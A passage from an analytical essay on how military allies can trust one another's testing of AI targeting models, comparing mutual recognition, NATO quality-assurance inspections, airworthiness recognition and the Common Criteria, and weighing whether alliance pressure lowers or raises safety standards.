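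Later answers to the question of when one ally can rely on another's tests come mostly from practice. The rules that European military airworthiness authorities revised in 2025 also begin with a self-assessment, but experts from another country then review the evidence and visit. This process is closer to mutual recognition, one of four alternatives to relying on an ally's word.

### Four alternatives and what they disclose

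| Route | What state A must disclose | Who judges | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | That the system fits an agreed case | State A | B cannot check the claim |
| Retesting by the adopter | A working copy of the model or remote access to it, with its version and intended use | State B | B has to repeat the work after updates |
| Joint testing | The results of the shared test, including the failures | Both states | They must agree on conditions and scoring |
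| Trusted third party | The model and test file to the third party, but only a verdict to B | The third party | Both states must trust the same body |
| Mutual recognition | How A's testers work, then a certificate for each system | State A, after B has examined its testers | B relies on tests it did not see |

Retesting gives B the most direct evidence, but it exposes either A's model or B's test pictures. If A hands over the model, B's engineers can study its weaknesses and perhaps copy it. If B instead sends its test pictures to a computer that A controls, A can record them and train the model on them.

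In a joint test, both states see the same failures, and each can then apply its own limit to the results. They can already hold such tests at shared ranges. But A has to let B see the model's worst results, and B has to reveal which conditions it is worried about.

A third party could keep A's model secret from B and B's pictures secret from A, which none of the other routes does. But the third party may not see everything either. Danks and Trusilo mention that pymetrics, which makes hiring software, withheld some details of its system from the outside team that audited it. A body that held many allies' models and test files would also be an attractive target for spies.

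Under mutual recognition, the ally that tests a system mostly discloses information about its testers rather than about the system. It has to explain its methods, its rules and the qualifications of its staff, but it can keep most individual results to itself. Allies have used versions of this for years, although nobody designed them for AI.

### Factory inspections under STANAG 4107

If Norway buys drone batteries from a factory in Poland, STANAG 4107 allows it to ask the Polish government to inspect the factory on its behalf instead of sending its own inspectors. NATO's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* (2025), the latest edition, limits these requests to cases where the buyer cannot satisfactorily check quality after delivery and needs inspection at the source to reduce a known risk.

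NATO (2025) describes the steps in a companion document. Norway sends Poland a request listing what could go wrong, and Poland must also receive a copy of the contract. Poland can accept all or part of the request, or reject it. If it accepts, an inspector plans checks around the listed risks and watches how the factory handles them. The inspector must tell Norway immediately if serious defects prevent the inspection from continuing, and must send a closing report.

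Norway accepts Poland's inspection work, but the inspector does not accept the batteries for Norway or certify that they are safe to fly. NATO explicitly excludes product acceptance and any product certification, such as airworthiness, from the process.

Several features help make the inspectors trustworthy. They work for a government, not the factory, and each member must define the training and competence its inspectors need. Norway can ask for reports during the work and give feedback on it. The service is normally free, so Poland earns nothing by approving a bad battery. Poland may also need Norwegian inspectors next year, so it has a reason to do the job properly.

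If the batteries are defective, the supplier remains responsible and Poland has no liability, although it must help with the investigation. That makes it easier for Poland to agree, but Poland also risks little beyond its reputation if it inspects carelessly.

The inspection also can't be stricter than the contract. If a contract for an AI model requires tests only in summer, the inspector has no basis for demanding tests in snow.

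Coverage is incomplete too. In March 2025 NATO still listed no ratification response from Albania or North Macedonia. The United States and other members ratified the agreement with reservations, according to *246.406 Foreign governments* (2026) in the Pentagon's procurement rules, DFARS. Only NATO members and agencies are entitled to the mutual service, so Australia and Japan need separate agreements.

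### Recognition between airworthiness authorities

Military airworthiness authorities decide whether their country's military aircraft are safe to fly, and approve the companies that design, build and repair them. Twenty-six member states of the European Defence Agency agreed in November 2008 to set up a forum to bring their rules closer together, according to *Harmonising Military Airworthiness* (2015).

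The forum also wrote a process for authorities to recognise one another. The MAWA Forum's *EMAD R Recognition Process* (2025) warns that an authority that takes another's work at face value risks a product that falls below its own standards. It argues that the only way to make an informed judgement is to "look and compare".

The authority that wants recognition first answers a long set of questions based on international civil aviation guidance. The section on its legal powers and organisation is compulsory. The others cover inspection, production and aircraft certification, and the two authorities choose the ones they need. The answers must include detailed evidence, since reviewers learn very little from a plain "yes".

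Reviewers from the other country study the answers and then visit. They should be independent and have audit training, and each country's team has to reach its own conclusions even when several teams visit together. If the authority misses a goal, the reviewers can accept the gap, ask for a correction or do extra checks themselves.

The recognising authority then issues a certificate and an agreement that can list which aircraft and approvals it will accept. For example, Spain could recognise the Italian authority and then accept an Italian-approved repair to an aircraft both countries fly, without redoing all the engineering work. In early 2015, Italy, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom set out to recognise one another by the end of January 2016.

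After that, the main safeguard is a duty to report significant changes, including new regulations, a change in the authority's independence and a large cut in qualified staff. The forum prefers a full review every four years, and either side can suspend or leave the arrangement at any time by letter. If a similar agreement had covered AI testing rather than airworthiness, the United States would probably have had to notify its partners when it halved the Pentagon's operational test office in 2025.

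The biggest weakness of the process, which the MAWA Forum states openly, is that it does not assess whether an authority's certification code is valid or appropriate, because that would take months instead of three or four days. It can establish that competent engineers follow their own rules, but not that the rules are strict enough. This matters less for aircraft, because engineers have learned from decades of accidents what a good code should contain. But national rules for AI often leave out the numbers that B would most want to compare.

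Recognition also leaves responsibility with the state that relies on it. If Spain accepts a faulty Italian approval, the Italian authority has no liability. The forum's process is only a recommendation that states can adapt, so two certificates of recognition may rest on quite different amounts of checking.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls and smartcards. The manufacturer states its security claims and which parts of the product they cover. An accredited laboratory tests those claims, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and other countries recognise the resulting certificate. More than thirty countries take part, according to Patel's *SoK* (2026). Some, such as Cyprus, which joined in August 2025, accept certificates but don't issue them (Common Criteria Portal, *News and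 Events*, 2025).

Evaluations can follow a scale of seven levels, and *Chain of trust* (2024) notes that higher levels give more assurance but cost more. The first worldwide arrangement, from 2000, recognised certificates up to level 4. Its narrower replacement took effect in September 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity authority BSI, explains that the replacement covers certificates that strictly follow a jointly written specification for a type of product. It recognises other product certificates only up to level 2, with an addition for how the manufacturer fixes flaws.

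A likely reason is that the higher levels depend more on the evaluator's judgement, which is hard to compare between countries. With a joint specification, two laboratories can at least run the same tests. The change affects many products. *Chain of trust* found that 97% of certified smartcards were at level 4 or higher, so the worldwide arrangement recognises their full level only if they follow a joint specification.

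The laboratories need accreditation, and the national bodies check their work. The manufacturer's claims and a summary report are public, although the laboratory's full report is not. These controls are useful, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory known for being strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

Patel, a former evaluator at an accredited laboratory in the United States, lists serious flaws that researchers found in products with high-level certificates. In one case, they defeated a certified device for entering bank card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. He does not say how common such failures are, and his own experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

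Manufacturers can also set the scope of an evaluation to exclude the features customers use most. The certificate is then accurate but easy to misread. An AI supplier could do the same by certifying how its model performs on tanks in open fields when the buyer mainly cares about towns.

Countries have not applied the arrangement uniformly either. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), 45.9% of survey participants saw a lack of mutual recognition among the countries where their products were sold. The United States listed certified products for two years and the other countries for five, so a three-year-old certificate could be current in Canada but archived in the United States. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, had already listed a rigid framework and rapid changes in technology among the problems with the standard.

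### What survives frequent updates

Suppose state A releases a new version of its tank-finding model every month. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version in one configuration, and Patel counts both continuous software updates and AI components among the unsolved problems. An evaluation often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it takes months or years, so A would have replaced the version before it was certified.

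Periodic re-evaluation is also too slow. When a product combines separately certified parts, such as a chip and the software on it, German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate every 18 months. A would release 18 versions of its model in that time. Reusing evidence that still applies helps more. If A changes only the model, its tests of the drone's radio link may still be valid, but its tests of how the model works with the camera may not be, because the new version might handle the same blurred picture differently.

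Recognition of the testers holds up best when the model is updated, because it isn't tied to any version. B could examine A's test organisation once and then rely on it for each update, as long as A reported changes to its staff and rules. But B would also have to judge the rules themselves, which the airworthiness authorities don't do. It would need to know how many pictures A tests after an update, which old skills it checks again and who can block a release. This might take months.

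Inspections like those under STANAG 4107 could also continue from one version to the next. An inspector at the developer's office could check that the test pictures stay out of the training data and that the version on the drone is the one the testers approved. NATO's guidance for writing contracts already includes questions about whether a product contains new software and whether its configuration will change during its life. If the answer is "yes", "maybe" or "unknown", the buyer should normally put NATO quality requirements in the contract. The answer is always yes for a model that A retrains every month, but the buyer still has to add the error limit to the contract.

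The joint specifications that became central to the Common Criteria in 2014 suit updates well, because a computer can repeat a fixed set of tests overnight on pictures that B or a third party keeps hidden from A. But repeated testing gives a model more chances to pass by luck. A model whose true error rate is exactly B's limit of 0.1% has a 5% chance of classifying 2,995 pictures without an error. If A submits twelve versions in a year, all with that error rate, and B tests each on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. To bring the yearly chance back down to about 5%, B would need roughly 5,480 pictures for each test.

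Even an overnight test would take too long for a model that engineers retrain in flight, as the AUKUS partners have done. B could instead approve the retraining procedure in advance, require a short test on board and make the drone go back to its last approved model if the new one fails. But 30 pictures without an error would support no tighter limit on the error rate than about 9.5%, and B would have to decide before the flight whether its artillery may fire on that evidence.

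## The argument that alliance pressure lowers safety standards

If state B's officers refuse to act on a model that state A retrained an hour ago, they may hold up the whole coalition. State B therefore has a reason to accept less evidence than it would if it were fighting alone. The argument that alliances lower safety standards starts from cases like this one:

1. Allies set common rules by consensus, and consensus settles near what the least demanding member will accept.
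2. The strongest military power sets the pace at which the others adopt AI, and supplies many of their systems.
3. The others relax their own rules so that they can keep working with it.
4. Extra effort by the strictest members does little for a joint mission, so they have little reason to keep it up.

If all four premises are true, members of an alliance will probably end up with lower safety bars than they would have chosen alone. If state B loosens its limit because an enemy is massing troops on its border, the alliance may not be the cause, since B might have done the same without allies. And if the alliance agrees on a limit of 5% while state B keeps its own limit of 0.1%, no member's bar has dropped.

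### How consensus weakens a text

Suppose five allies negotiate a common limit on how often a model may mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. The tightest limits they would accept are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. If all five have to agree, the common limit will be 5%, because the fifth ally will block anything tighter.

Something similar happened in Geneva in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, discussed rules for autonomous weapons. Seven states, including the NATO member Belgium, had proposed spending 25 days in 2027 negotiating a new protocol (Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots'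 by 2028*).

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the drafts through the last two days. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night, the planned protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but by 3:30 that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same outcome, two more years of discussion with no commitment to binding rules.

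The least demanding states did not get everything they wanted. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, reports that the United States had proposed taking five years but accepted two.

Every party had a veto, so the states that wanted a treaty could have blocked the weak text. They presumably let it pass because they preferred it to no text, which Russia seemed content to accept. Consensus therefore favours whichever party minds failure least, and in an alliance that is not always the least demanding member. If five allies want to build a drone together and the strictest is paying a quarter of the cost, the others have good reason to accept its tests.

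The Geneva talks are also an imperfect comparison because Russia did most of the blocking, and it is not an ally of the states it blocked. NATO's own record is mixed. Its principles set no error rates, but its 2024 strategy covers testing in more detail than its 2021 strategy, even though every member had to consent to both. Not every member has to ratify a STANAG, so a smaller group could adopt a strict one as long as no member formally objected.

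A weak common rule is also only a minimum, so the ally that wants a 0.1% error limit can keep it, as NATO's principles explicitly allow. But it may find that limit harder to defend at home. Showing an error rate below 5% takes 59 pictures without an error, while showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. A finance ministry might well question paying for 2,936 pictures that NATO doesn't require. A common minimum could plausibly weaken a national rule in this way, but there is no public example of this happening with military AI.

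### The leader's pace and the leader's products

The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) writes in a brief of 24 November 2026 that NATO's unity on AI has depended on American leadership. European members assumed that US policy would stay within the consensus behind NATO's AI strategy and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the agreed principles. According to the brief, competition with China led the United States under the second Trump administration to "cast aside many of the concerns" behind the strategy. The brief cites NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's new AI strategy as evidence.

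The brief is good evidence that American priorities have changed, but weaker evidence about testing, because it relies on policy documents and does not compare how the Pentagon tested any weapon before and after the change. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is also still in force. ICDS reports that European governments want to adopt AI safely and transparently and do not value speed for its own sake. That is a split within the alliance, and the argument holds only if the Europeans follow the Americans.

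They might do so because of what they buy. Another ICDS brief distinguishes two kinds of dependency on foreign arms. Industrial dependency means a state has to import a weapon because it can't make one. Political dependency means it relies on exporters who may be unwilling to supply it.

Suppose state B cannot build a tank-finding drone and wants to buy 20 from an American company, which has tested its model on 299 pictures of desert. The company has an order for thousands from the US Army, so it has little reason to collect 2,995 pictures of snow for a much smaller customer. State B can pay for the test itself, go without the drone, or accept the American evidence. Accepting the evidence is the cheapest way to get the drone, so state B could do so without any pressure from Washington.

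European governments have more alternatives than they used to. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that investment in European defence technology companies reached nearly $9 billion in 2025. It cites this as an example of new links between the American and European industries, so a European supplier may still depend on American technology or money. A European company could also sell a badly tested model, so buying at home helps state B mainly if the company will run the tests state B asks for.

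### Whether the allies followed

Allies have a motive to stay close to the United States. A workshop report from William & Mary, an American university, warns that diverging approaches to military technology endanger transatlantic defence cooperation. If this motive were strong enough to change policy, one would expect allies to avoid signing statements on military AI that the United States refuses to sign.

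The 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña produced such a statement. Its 20 non-binding principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and robust testing (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Neither the United States nor China endorsed it (RSIS, 2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 states as endorsing it, including 24 NATO members. More than three-quarters of America's 31 NATO allies have therefore endorsed a text that the United States did not.

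Endorsing a non-binding text is easy and shows little about how many test images a ministry's testers use. Endorsements had also fallen since the earlier summits, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, thought some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies (ThePrint). *World Powers Failed to Agree on Control Over Military AI* (Орлонская), a less well-sourced article, reports participants saying that tension between the United States and Europe affected who signed. That would directly support the claim that allies relax their positions to please Washington, but the article names no state that held back for this reason.

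Votes at the United Nations show the same pattern as the REAIM list. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), so at most three other NATO members could have done the same.

The Geneva talks are better evidence for the argument because a binding treaty would have restricted what states could build. Allies were divided. Belgium was one of the seven states asking for negotiations, and the Netherlands had chaired the expert group whose draft more than 70 states accepted as a basis for negotiating (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, Britain, France, Germany, Türkiye, Japan and South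 Korea resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Several of these countries are among America's most capable military partners.

Accounts of these positions conflict. The same summary reports that European and NATO states supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen opponents. Some governments may have been willing to discuss a protocol while hoping for something weaker.

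Even if the six did side with the United States, they may not have done so because of the alliance. France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty in 2017, long before the current American administration took office. Countries with large arms industries and modern armed forces have their own reasons to avoid a ban.

Diplomatic positions are an imperfect guide to the safety standards a government applies. A ministry can sign every declaration and still let a general accept an ally's untested model for one operation. Outsiders would not notice, because governments rarely publish their thresholds or exceptions. No ally appears to have announced loosening its AI testing rules to keep working with the United States, but a government that loosened them would be unlikely to announce it.

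### Cluster munitions and landmines

Allies faced a similar problem when many of them banned weapons that the United States kept. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines forbids its parties to help anyone do what it prohibits. This worried states whose troops served alongside American units. When Australia, Britain and Canada joined, they declared that merely taking part in an operation with forces that use landmines would not count as help.

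The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode until a civilian touches them. Article 21 makes an exception that lets a party's forces cooperate with a non-party that might use these weapons. The party still may not make, stockpile or use cluster munitions, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of weapon. It must try to discourage others from using them.

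The last part of that prohibition is narrow. If a Canadian officer asks for air support and an American pilot chooses the bomb, the choice is not within Canada's exclusive control. Canada's 2014 law also lets Canadian officers in a combined operation direct or authorise activities that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions. This is the clearest precedent for the claim that allies relax their rules to keep working with a stronger partner, because they would hardly have needed the clause if they had not wanted to keep fighting alongside the United States.

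But the clause probably made it easier for America's allies to join. Britain, which gave up its stockpile under the treaty, might otherwise have refused to sign it. Alliance pressure weakened the ban for joint operations, but the national ban on making and using the weapons survived.

It also survived a test in 2023, when the United States agreed to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. About two-thirds of NATO's members had joined the convention by then, and Britain, Canada and Spain publicly disagreed with the decision, according to Friends of Europe's *Arms control scores a victory, but a massive agenda lies ahead*. They did not change their own rules to match Washington's, but they did not stop the delivery either.

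An exception like Article 21 would be harder to apply to AI. With a bomb, it is usually clear whose aircraft dropped it. In the artillery case, state A's model finds the target and state B's guns fire, so state B cannot keep to its own rules by leaving the forbidden part to its ally. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asks whose evidence threshold should apply when allies share a system that works faster than a person can review. He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field the system. Software could then withhold a report from state B's guns if the evidence met only state A's threshold. States would first need reliable error rates for the model in each condition, which they often don't have.

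### Pressure from allies or fear of Russia

Five NATO members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

The withdrawals seem to be a response to the threat from Russia rather than a case of allies lowering their standards to America's level. The United States never joined either treaty, but all five countries joined the landmine treaty anyway and stayed for years while their troops served with American forces. They also stayed in 2020, when the first Trump administration loosened its rules on using landmines. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was the change that came before 2025, and the governments gave the threat from Russia as their reason for leaving.

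Russia may also help explain who endorsed the A Coruña text. The table covers the 31 NATO members other than the United States.

| Land border with Russia? | Endorsed the A Coruña text | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (6 members) | Finland, Norway | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| No (25 members) | 22 members | Montenegro, North Macedonia, Slovakia |

Two-thirds of the members that border Russia are missing from the list, compared with about one in eight of the others. Fear of Russia could explain this pattern, but so could a wish to please the United States, because the border states rely heavily on American protection. The Baltic states often coordinate their decisions, so the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Absence from the list may not mean refusal either, since ten countries have joined since the summit.

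Comparing Finland and Norway helps a little to separate the causes. Both border Russia and endorsed the AI principles, but Finland left the landmine treaty and Norway did not. A government that fears its neighbour may therefore drop a restriction on a weapon it wants while still supporting principles for AI, and another in a similar position may keep both.

For AI testing, the landmine precedent suggests watching what a border state does when it needs a weapon quickly. Suppose Estonia fielded a drone after 299 trials instead of the full 2,995. The main cause would be the adversary if Estonia expected an attack before testers could finish, but the alliance if it had time for the full test and skipped it because an American unit wanted a common system by spring. An alliance can also reduce the pressure an adversary creates, because a state that is confident of its allies' help can wait longer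 for better evidence. Doubts about American protection may therefore lower a state's safety standards more than American pressure does.

### Five systems in one mission

The remaining premise is that extra effort by the strictest allies brings little joint benefit. Suppose a mission depends on five national systems, and it fails if any one of them fails. One system fails 10% of the time and the other four fail 1% of the time. If failures are independent, the mission succeeds only when all five work, so its chance of failure is

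1 − 0.90 × 0.99^4 = 13.5%

The table shows what happens if one or more of the allies change their systems.

| Change | Mission fails |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| One good system improves from 1% to 0.1% | 12.8% |
| All four good systems improve from 1% to 0.1% | 10.4% |
| The weak system improves from 10% to 1% | 4.9% |
| One good system slips from 1% to 10% | 21.4% |
| All four good systems slip from 1% to 10% | 41.0% |

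A strict ally that makes its system ten times more reliable lowers the mission's failure rate by less than one percentage point, while bringing the weak system up to the others' level lowers it by nearly nine percentage points. Even if all four strict allies had perfect systems, the mission would still fail 10% of the time.

Testing increases the difference, because the strict ally needs about ten times as many trials as the weak ally to prove its improvement.

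The premise is therefore right about extra effort in this mission, but it doesn't follow that strict allies can relax. The last two rows show that if just one of them slips to 10%, the mission fails more than a fifth of the time.

By the same calculation, the strict allies have a reason to help the weak one. Suppose a failed mission costs €100 million, shared equally by the five allies. Improving one good system to 0.1% saves the group about €790,000 per mission on average, but the ally that improves it gets only a fifth of that. Improving the weak system to 1% saves about €8.6 million, or €1.7 million for each ally. A strict ally therefore gains about eleven times as much from the weak ally's improvement as from its own. The weak ally also gets only a fifth of the saving, so it may spend too little unless the others contribute.

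To help an ally with a weak system, the other allies have to know which system is weak. A state that keeps its error rates secret may receive no help, and its allies may spend their money on systems that were already good enough. Helping could also require access to the weak ally's training data, which it may refuse to give.

#### When strictness helps more

Some parts of a mission don't work like a chain, because one state can catch another's errors. In the artillery case, a bus is shelled only if state A's model reports it as a tank and state B's officer misses the mistake. If the model makes the error 1% of the time and the officer misses one such error in ten, a bus is shelled 0.1% of the time. If state B trains its officers to miss only one in a hundred, the rate falls to 0.01%. State B can therefore cut the risk of shelling a bus tenfold without any change to state A's model.

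State B also uses its systems outside the coalition, where it gets the full benefit of making them more reliable. A government may also insist on a low error rate because of its legal duties, or because its voters would not forgive it for mistakenly killing civilians, regardless of the effect on the overall mission. The premise about joint benefit leaves out these reasons for being strict.

#### When the systems have the same supplier

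The calculations above assume that failures are independent. If five armies buy the same model, snow that makes it fail in one country's drone will probably make it fail in the others too.

When a mission depends on every system in a chain working, it can be more reliable if the systems fail together. If five systems each fail 1% of the time independently, the mission fails 4.9% of the time. If all five always fail together, it fails only 1% of the time.

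However, allies that share a model are much less able to check each other's results. If two independent models each mistake a bus for a tank once in a hundred pictures, both will make that mistake on the same picture about once in 10,000. If the two allies use the same model, both will make it once in a hundred, and the second ally's agreement adds no information. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools the model can use it against all five armies, and one bad update can damage all their systems on the same day. There seems to be no well-documented case of this in allied military AI, so the size of the risk is a matter of judgement.

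When allies share a supplier, one ally's strictness can also benefit the others. Suppose all five armies use one model that fails 10% of the time, and it fails for all of them on the same occasions. If one strict customer persuades the supplier to cut that rate to 1%, and the supplier gives everyone the new version, the whole mission's failure rate also falls to 1%. But a supplier will probably listen most to its largest customer, which for an American company is usually the Pentagon.

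## The argument that alliance pressure raises safety standards

The argument that alliances raise safety standards also starts from shared suppliers, since one customer's demand for better testing can benefit allies that never asked for it. It relies on this mechanism and three others:

1. States without rules for military AI adopt those of allies that have them.
2. Strict buyers can make a supplier meet their standard for every customer.
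3. Using systems together forces states to document their tests and show them to others.
4. Strict members can refuse to take part, or limit how they do, which gives the others a reason to meet their standard.

Each mechanism could work without the others, so the argument can hold for one system and fail for another.

### How American wording spread

The five American principles for military AI began as a recommendation in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, spent 15 months on them. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020, as the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports. Twenty months later, NATO endorsed six principles of its own.

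| Subject | American text, 2020 | NATO text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Uses | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" |
| What to test | "safety, security and effectiveness" | "safety, security, and robustness" |
| Switching off | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "disengagement or deactivation of systems" |
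| Records | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation" | "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" |

NATO almost certainly based its principles on the American text, but it made lawfulness a separate principle and added a mention of certification. It dropped "auditable" and "documentation", the two words that would have helped an ally most. It also replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness", which a model can have without being effective. For example, a model that never reports a tank is robust because fog and snow don't change its answers, but it can't detect tanks.

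The phrase about well-defined uses also spread to the American-led political declaration of 2023. Australia's 2026 policy uses NATO's version of the phrase, though this may be a coincidence, since software engineers often talk about use cases. Britain wrote its own five principles in 2022, in different words.

It is much less clear that testing changed, even in the United States. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work of applying its principles into 64 tasks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of them were incomplete in April 2026. The responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The figures come from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, which audits for Congress. The Pentagon told GAO that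 it had 378 uses of AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) cites officials who say that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines.

These numbers describe management more than testing. An unfinished task could be a training course, for example. The Pentagon also had a directive on autonomous weapons years before it had AI principles. Britain's rules on retesting an updated model are more exact than the American ones, so Britain can't simply have copied them. No ally appears to have published test results from before and after it adopted its principles. There is therefore almost no evidence that testing improved as a result, although there is good evidence that the language spread.

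States that copy a leader may also copy its later changes. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy headed its section on "responsible AI" "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to GAO, responsible AI now means using models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A state that models its first AI rules on Washington's in 2027 could adopt these priorities instead of the 2020 ones. However, a rule can outlast the leader's support for it once another state has copied it into its own policy, and NATO has not publicly changed its six principles since the American strategy came out.

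### When one strict customer changes the product for everyone

California once set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers often sold the cleaner cars in other states too. Political scientists call this the California effect. The law professor Anu Bradford describes a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gives five conditions for this effect. The table applies them to a group of strict European armies that want to buy a tank-finding drone.

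| Condition | Do the strict armies meet it? |
|---|---|
| A market too large for suppliers to ignore | Only if several of them buy together |
| Institutions that can write and enforce the rules | Partly, since even Britain reports a shortage of qualified staff |
| The political will to set strict rules | In their stated policies, yes |
| Customers who cannot move away to escape the rules | Yes, but a supplier can decline to sell to them |
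| A product that is hard to split into versions | Often true of the model, less often of its settings |

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the EU's planned AI Act would spread its standards beyond the EU. They expected this for some high-risk products, such as medical devices, but thought it less likely for various government applications, whose markets tend to be more regional. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems, so armies that want strict standards would have to write them into contracts.

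A strict army's demands about training data are more likely to reach a supplier's other customers than its demands about human approval, because the supplier would have to create separate versions earlier in development. If state B wants a model that works in snow, the supplier has to collect winter pictures, train the model again and then maintain two models. If state B only wants a human to choose every target, the supplier can sell it the same drone with the autonomous mode disabled. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which responded to a rule change in Europe with a software update that limited Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

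Developers generally have reason to keep a single version of their software, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, while maintaining a second one is expensive. Engineers have to fix each fault twice and testers have to check every update twice, so monthly updates require 24 rounds of tests a year instead of 12. Allies that exchange models, as the AUKUS partners do, have another reason to prefer a common version.

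#### A worked example with invented figures

A company has an order for 5,000 drones from a large army that accepts a model tested only in the desert. Several strict allies together want 1,000 drones that also work in snow. Developing and testing the snow model costs €6 million. Keeping the desert model in service alongside it costs another €2 million.

| What the strict allies require | One strict version for everyone | Two versions |
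|---|---|---|
| A better model only | €6 million | €6 million + €2 million = €8 million |
| A better model and a camera that costs €1,000 more per drone | €6 million + €6 million = €12 million | €6 million + €1 million + €2 million = €9 million |

If only the software changes, the company saves €2 million by giving everyone the strict version. If the strict version also needs the camera, giving it to everyone costs more than making two versions, because the company would have to fit the camera to 5,000 drones whose buyer didn't ask for it. The two options cost the same when the extra equipment costs €400 per drone (€2 million divided by 5,000).

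The company also has to decide whether to serve the strict allies at all. If it earns €10,000 on each drone before these costs, their order brings in €10 million, which covers the €6 million for the snow model. A single ally ordering 300 drones would bring in only €3 million. The company would turn that ally down unless the ally paid another €10,000 per drone or other customers shared the cost.

#### The largest customer

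The order for 5,000 drones brings in €50 million, five times as much as the strict allies' order. If the two customers want incompatible things, the company will probably do what the larger one wants.

The allies could easily disagree about how long testing should take. The Pentagon wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, while state B's snow test requires 60 days of collecting pictures. The company could send the American customer an untested update and the strict allies an older, tested one, but it would then have to maintain two versions. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in areas including test and evaluation are "now treated as operational risks". The Pentagon might therefore object if a supplier delayed a release for an ally's tests.

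Disagreements about permitted uses are harder to solve with one product. The US Army loses nothing if its drone also works in snow, but it would lose an option if the contract or the software ruled out autonomous attacks. When Anthropic insisted on such limits, the Pentagon turned to other vendors. In October 2026 it also sent its acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI that supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). If suppliers change their models to meet such demands, allies that buy the same models will get even the changes they don't want.

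The dominant buyer, the United States, can also be the strict one. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an enemy who adapts, and an ally with no such rule benefits if it buys a drone that has passed them. This may be the most realistic way for a strict buyer to raise standards within NATO, because European countries would not need to place a joint order. However, allies could lose the benefit if the Pentagon relaxed the directive.

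No supplier appears to have announced that it tests a military AI system more thoroughly for all customers because one ally demanded it. This effect is well established for some civilian products but is still a prediction for military AI.

### What joint use brings into the open

Before acting on coordinates that state A's model produced, state B's officers might ask to see the model's test record. If the record has gaps, state A's engineers would have to keep a better one, which would help them find faults even if state B never read it. In the AUKUS trials, the partners tested one another's vehicles directly by attacking them to expose faults.

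But allies can also use a system together without asking for its test record. Nine members were already using Maven when NATO bought it. A tenth army might buy such a system only because the other nine use it, even if none of them has measured how often the system is wrong.

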